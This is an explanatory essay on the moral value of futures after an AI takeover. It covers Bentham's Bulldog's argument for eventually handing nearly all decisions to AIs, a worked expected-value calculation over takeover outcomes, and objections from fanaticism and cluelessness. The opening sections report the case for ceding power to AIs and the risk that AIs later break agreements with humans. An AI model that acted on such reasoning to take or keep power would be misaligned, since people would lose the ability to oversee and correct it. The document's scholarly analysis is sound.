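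Bentham's Bulldog would not trust any current system with this role. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden plans, and should check that they are good at philosophy and have stable preferences that change only for good reasons. The AIs should also have done well at less important work, such as running a company. Before handing over all decisions, people would spend a period making the most important ones mostly in consultation with the AIs.

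One objection to an unaligned future is that people would lose their say in decisions. Bentham's Bulldog answers that conscious AIs may one day vastly outnumber people, and would have no say if people kept power. Giving them political rights would follow the liberal tradition, and would eventually let them make nearly every decision. This argument will be more persuasive to people who care about who is represented, or about the quality of decisions, than to those who think a community should govern itself even if others would do it better.

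The proposed compromise would keep only nearby space under human values, which is a very small part of the region at stake. Soares gives the region a radius of about 250 million light-years, and a sphere with a tenth of that radius has a thousandth of the volume. People could therefore keep everything within 25 million light-years, including the Milky Way and Andromeda, while the AIs used the other 99.9% of the region for whatever they judged best.

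Making the agreement last would be much harder. Once the AIs controlled everything else, people could not enforce the boundary, and a trial at running a company can't show how an AI behaves when nobody can overrule it. Bentham's Bulldog also wants AIs that change their values in response to good arguments. Such an AI might keep its promise for a million years and then become convinced that people were wasting their galaxies.

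The essay concerns whether to hand over power and mostly leaves the timing open, so it is compatible with Christiano's advice to keep people in control while they learn which AIs deserve trust. But Bentham's Bulldog worries that steps to prevent a near-term handover would make a later one less likely.

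## A worked assessment, and how such assessments go wrong

An analyst who has chosen outcomes, probabilities, values, an ethical view and an alternative can combine them in a single calculation. The inputs to the calculation below only illustrate the method. They are not a forecast and don't come from any published estimate or survey.

Suppose an unaligned AI is already in control. The probabilities are 35% for class A (extinction, then a civilisation of AIs), 40% for class B (comfort without power), 20% for class C (poverty and marginalisation) and 5% for class D (worse than an empty universe).

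### The total view

Suppose the AIs create little good on purpose and almost none as a by-product. Futures in classes A, B and C are then worth about 0.05 each, and futures in class D are worth −0.5. The value of the future under unaligned AI is

U = (0.35 + 0.40 + 0.20) × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0225

If human control is worth 0.30, the takeover loses about 93% of that value. Class D has only a 5% probability, but it cancels more than half of the 0.0475 that the other classes contribute.

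Classes A, B and C have the same value here on the assumption that the AIs use distant galaxies equally well in all three. The dispute over whether an AI would spare humanity therefore does not affect the result. If all of class A's probability moved to class B, U would still be 0.0225.

By-product value matters much more. If by-products are worth half as much as deliberate good, the earlier comparison of the two civilisations gives 0.525 for the AIs and 0.65 for people. With class D unchanged, U is 0.95 × 0.525 − 0.025, or about 0.474, and the takeover loses only about 27%. The first questions for anyone disputing the 93% are therefore whether the AIs and their workers would be conscious, and whether they would be happy.

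Class D can make U negative. If its probability doubles to 10%, with the extra five points coming from class A, the first set of values gives U = 0.90 × 0.05 − 0.10 × 0.5 = −0.005. The break-even probability is about 9%. Giving suffering twice the weight of happiness has nearly the same effect. If the harm in class D is all suffering and the other classes contain none, class D counts as −1 instead of −0.5, and U is −0.0025 even at the original 5%.

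These changes make less difference to the value of preventing a takeover. A measure that shifted five percentage points of probability from takeover to human control would gain 0.014 with the first values, 0.009 with high by-product value, and 0.015 with the larger chance of class D.

The two values of U make more difference to a choice between disasters. Suppose faster AI development would prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone and leave space empty, but add an equal chance of AI takeover. This is a very good trade if U is 0.474, but slightly worse than doing nothing if U is −0.005.

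### The person-affecting and species-preserving views

The scale for the person-affecting view sets death at 0 and the rest of an ordinary life without advanced AI at 1. On the earlier personal scale for people without power, 1 was a life under human control.

Suppose the AIs' medicine makes life in class B worth 3, poverty makes life in class C worth 0.3, and life in class D is as bad as an ordinary life is good, so it counts as −1. The expected value for someone alive today is

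0.35 × 0 + 0.40 × 3 + 0.20 × 0.3 + 0.05 × (−1) = 1.21

This is better than the 1 people would get if nobody ever built advanced AI. If life in class B is worth only 1, because the AIs keep people comfortable but don't extend their lives, the sum is 0.41. The break-even value for class B is about 2.5.

A value of 3 also depends on everybody in class B surviving the takeover. If a quarter of them die and the survivors' lives are worth 3, the average falls to 2.25 and the sum to 0.91. If more than about 17.5% die, the takeover is worse than no AI.

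A takeover is still worse than AI under human control. If human-controlled AI would give everyone a life worth 3, a takeover loses about 60% of that value. If the chance of takeover is 20%, the expected value of building AI is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.21 = 2.64, which falls to 2.48 if class B is worth 1. Under these assumptions, the quality of life under unaligned AI hardly affects whether to build AI. Bostrom's 2026 model addresses the separate question of when to build it.

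On the species-preserving view, what matters is the chance that humankind survives. If nobody survives in class D, that chance is 60%, the combined probability of classes B and C. If the probability of class D doubled and the increase came entirely from class A, the chance of survival would still be 60%, because humankind dies out in both classes.

| View and inputs | Result under unaligned AI | Compared with | Verdict | Deciding input |
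|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, low by-product value | 0.0225 | Human control, 0.30 | Loses about 93% | Value of by-products |
| Total view, high by-product value | 0.474 | Human control, 0.65 | Loses about 27% | Value of by-products |
| Total view, low by-product value, class D at 10% | −0.005 | Human control, 0.30 | Slightly worse than an empty universe | Probability of class D |
| Person-affecting view, class B worth 3 | 1.21 | No advanced AI, 1 | Better | Value of life in class B |
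| Person-affecting view, class B worth 1 | 0.41 | No advanced AI, 1 | Worse | Value of life in class B |
| Species-preserving view | 60% chance of survival | Certain survival, 100% | Loses 40 percentage points | Probability that anyone survives |

### Common errors

The 35% for class A assumes that a takeover has happened. If the chance of takeover is 20%, the unconditional chance of a takeover that kills everyone is 7%. An analyst who uses 7% for class A without changing the other classes will have probabilities that add up to only 72%. The mistake is harder to spot if the analyst then raises class B to 68% to bring the total back to 100%. The person-affecting result rises from 1.21 to 2.05, which makes a takeover look twice as good as having no AI. Writing the condition beside every probability is a better safeguard than checking the total.

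Rounding the value of unaligned futures to zero causes a small error in some cases and a large one in others. With the first set of values, the estimated benefit of preventing a takeover becomes 0.30 instead of about 0.28. With high by-product value, it becomes 0.65 instead of 0.18, more than three times too high. One sign of this error is that the answer stays the same whatever the analyst believes about AI consciousness or suffering.

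The reference alternative can also change halfway through an argument. Someone might say that we should build AI soon because human-controlled AI would make life three times as good, then dismiss the danger of takeover because a future after takeover, valued at 1.21, is still better than one without AI, valued at 1. The first claim treats human-controlled AI as a real possibility, so the harm of a takeover should be measured against 3. A reader can find this error by checking which number the analyst subtracts each time. It should be 3 when calculating the loss from a takeover and 1 when deciding whether to build AI at all.

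Counting the same deaths twice can reverse an assessment's conclusion. On the personal scale, class A already scores 0 because everyone in it has lost a life worth 1. Subtracting another 1 for each death lowers class A to −1 and the total from 1.21 to 0.86, so a takeover that seemed better than no AI now seems worse. The error is visible because class A then has the same score as class D, which is supposed to be worse than dying. An analyst can make the same mistake by lowering the average value of class B because many people die in the takeover, then moving probability from class B to class A to account for the same deaths.

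False precision is the easiest error to see. The result, 0.0225, has three significant digits, but nobody could defend even one digit of the inputs. If class D could have any probability from 2% to 15%, and the other classes could be worth anything from 0.01 to 0.2, U lies between about −0.07 and 0.19. Human control at 0.30 is better than anything in that range. But if human control could be worth as little as 0.1, the calculation can't show which is better.

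### Tiny chances of enormous value

Even if a calculation has none of these errors, expected value may be a bad rule to follow, because a large enough payoff can dominate the result no matter how unlikely it is.

Suppose there is a one in a trillion chance that physics would let an AI civilisation support a quadrillion times as much good as the near-best future on the value scale. That possibility adds 10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹² = 1,000 to U, and the 0.0225 from the four ordinary classes is negligible by comparison. If a human civilisation could do the same, the comparison depends on which of the two has a slightly better chance, which nobody has any evidence about.

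Philosophers call this "fanaticism". *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the claim that, for any tiny probability and any modest value, some finite value is so large that the tiny chance of it is better than the modest value for certain. In the paper's main example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one life from malaria for certain or fund research with a minute chance of letting infinitely many happy people live in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

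The idea seems just as strange when the gamble concerns one's own life. *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* describes a potion that almost certainly kills anyone who drinks it, but has a one in a billion chance of giving them a trillion years of happiness. A drinker gains a thousand years on average, yet few people would drink it.

#### Why fanaticism is hard to avoid

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how a series of reasonable choices can lead to the same result. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years and works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the man has a ticket for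 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night.

One way to avoid this result is to reject one of the steps. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "timid" if it sometimes refuses a tiny extra risk no matter how large the prize. A theory that accepts every swap is "reckless", which is nearly the same as fanatical in Wilkinson's sense. The other way to avoid the result is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

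An upper limit on value makes a theory timid. Under the earlier formula, a trillion good lives have half the maximum value. Suppose the choice is between some number of lives for certain and a 60% chance of twice as many. If the certain option is a million lives, the gamble is better. If it is ten trillion, the certain option is better, with an expected value of 0.91 of the maximum compared with 0.57, although the odds and proportions are the same. Wilkinson finds this inconsistency implausible, because someone who accepts the total view thinks each extra life adds as much as the last.

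He also raises the earlier objection that a limit makes our decisions depend on lives we can't affect. If a vanished civilisation had already contained 10¹⁸ good lives, the same formula would favour the gamble even with ten trillion lives at stake. Wilkinson uses ancient Egypt as his example, since it seems absurd to have to study Egyptian history before choosing between charities.

Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a limit on how bad an outcome can be, since another year of misery does not seem to matter less when many have come before it. An analyst who limits only how good an outcome can be would let tiny chances of immense suffering dominate the calculation.

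Another response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. But then a thousand laboratories could each ignore a one in two million risk of catastrophe that they add, although together they add a risk of about one in two thousand. Wilkinson points out that a sharp threshold also makes judgements absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability. A trivial benefit with a probability just above the threshold would be better than an astronomical one with a probability just below it.

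#### How much weight to give the objection

The simplest argument against fanaticism is that its conclusions are unbelievable. Wilkinson replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. This is a reason to distrust our reaction to the potion, but it doesn't show that our reaction is wrong.

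The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that maximising expected value makes sense for someone who can repeat a gamble many times, but we live only once. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on countless people's decisions, so if all of them take good long shots, some will succeed. This answer works when the chance of success is one in a million. If the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, everyone who ever lived on Earth could try and they would almost certainly all fail, so the answer works only if there are vastly more decision-makers elsewhere. Wilkinson thinks there may be infinitely many.

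An analyst can test how much an assessment of AI futures depends on fanaticism by removing every outcome with a probability below one in a million and recalculating. The worked assessment would not change, since its least likely outcome has a 5% chance. Many published estimates of takeover or extinction are also above 1%, so the case for taking the danger seriously doesn't depend on tiny probabilities.

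A single donation, by contrast, might change the chance of takeover by less than one in a billion. But if a million such donations would together change it by a tenth of a percentage point, ignoring each one would mean ignoring a substantial benefit. Petra Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities does not by itself defeat the case for caring about the far future, according to a summary of her paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*.

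### Effects that nobody can foresee

A second objection is that we can't know enough about the long-run effects of our actions to calculate their expected value. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) divides the problem into simple and complex forms.

In her example of the simple form, someone helps an old woman across the road. This delays both of them by a few seconds, which slightly changes other people's journeys and eventually affects which children those people conceive. The children and their descendants will do far more good or harm than the help itself did.

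These effects need not cancel out. Suppose an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit of good. On average, the total will be about 80 units from zero, so a one-unit benefit to the old woman is almost no evidence of whether helping her will make the world better.

Greaves argues that this does not prevent us from acting on expected value. Helping the old woman might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator, but walking past her might do so just as plausibly. The unforeseeable effects of either choice may be enormous, but their expected values are equal, so the benefit to her decides the matter.

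Greaves's reply depends on a version of the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The philosopher James Lenman rejects this principle because it can contradict itself. If we know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the principle gives red a probability of one half when we divide the possibilities into red and not red, but a much lower probability when we list all the colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false but thinks a narrower one must be true, since scientists rely on something like it to interpret medical trials. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between the simple and complex forms of cluelessness and concludes that the problem is worse than she thinks.

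#### When the reasons don't mirror each other

The complex form is harder to dismiss. It arises when we have some reasons to expect an action's long-run effects to be much better than the alternative's, other reasons to expect them to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Greaves gives the example of bednets that save children from malaria. Saving children affects the size of future populations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments differ and rest on different evidence, so we can't appeal to symmetry to give them equal weight.

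The same reasoning applies to delaying advanced AI. A delay would allow more time for alignment research, but it might do more harm than good if less careful developers caught up, a war began before AI could help prevent it, or the officials who enforced the delay kept their powers permanently.

This uncertainty is mainly about what our actions achieve, so it can remain even if we agree that human control is better than takeover. Suppose human control is worth 0.2775 more than an unaligned future, as in the first version of the worked assessment. If the evidence shows only that the effect of a delay lies somewhere between lowering the chance of takeover by five percentage points and raising it by two, the delay could be worth anything from 0.014 to −0.006, before counting its other effects.

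Greaves explores the idea that in such cases we should keep a set of probabilities instead of choosing one. On a permissive rule, an action is acceptable unless some alternative is better according to every probability in the set, so delaying and not delaying would both be acceptable. On a stricter rule, an action is unacceptable if an alternative is better according to any probability in the set, so neither would be acceptable, even though we have to do one or the other. Greaves also considers the sceptical response that rational people should settle on a probability and act on it, and says this may be right.

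#### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni goes further, arguing that our evidence about long-run consequences is too coarse to support even informal best guesses about which action does more good from an impartial standpoint. In 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum's *CFP*, a call for papers, invited critics to challenge the argument in a competition. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett 2026) reports that the competition received 76 essays. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, gave first place to Elliott Thornley but withheld a separate prize of up to $50,000 for an exceptional entry.

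In a competing account, *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, West (2026) suggests that we may know the relevant facts but have not had enough time to work out what they imply. On this model, he argues, we can estimate how much we have missed and reduce it by deliberating more. The account is most persuasive where the missing considerations follow from facts we already have. Thinking longer can help a chess player find a better move, but it could not have led someone in the Middle Ages to foresee nuclear weapons.

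Others object that the argument would rule out ordinary decisions too. Nobody can list every way that a sandwich might kill them, yet eating lunch is reasonable. Defenders can answer that we know roughly how digestion works and have eaten thousands of sandwiches, while nobody has watched a civilisation settle a galaxy. The main dispute is whether this is a difference of degree or of kind. If it is only a difference of degree, very uncertain forecasts can still guide us, though they should have wide ranges.

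DiGiovanni's argument damages the total view most, because that view counts effects everywhere and for billions of years. The person-affecting view requires less forecasting, although nobody can predict in detail the future of someone who might live for 1,400 years. An objection to gambling with people's lives without their consent does not depend on such distant effects.
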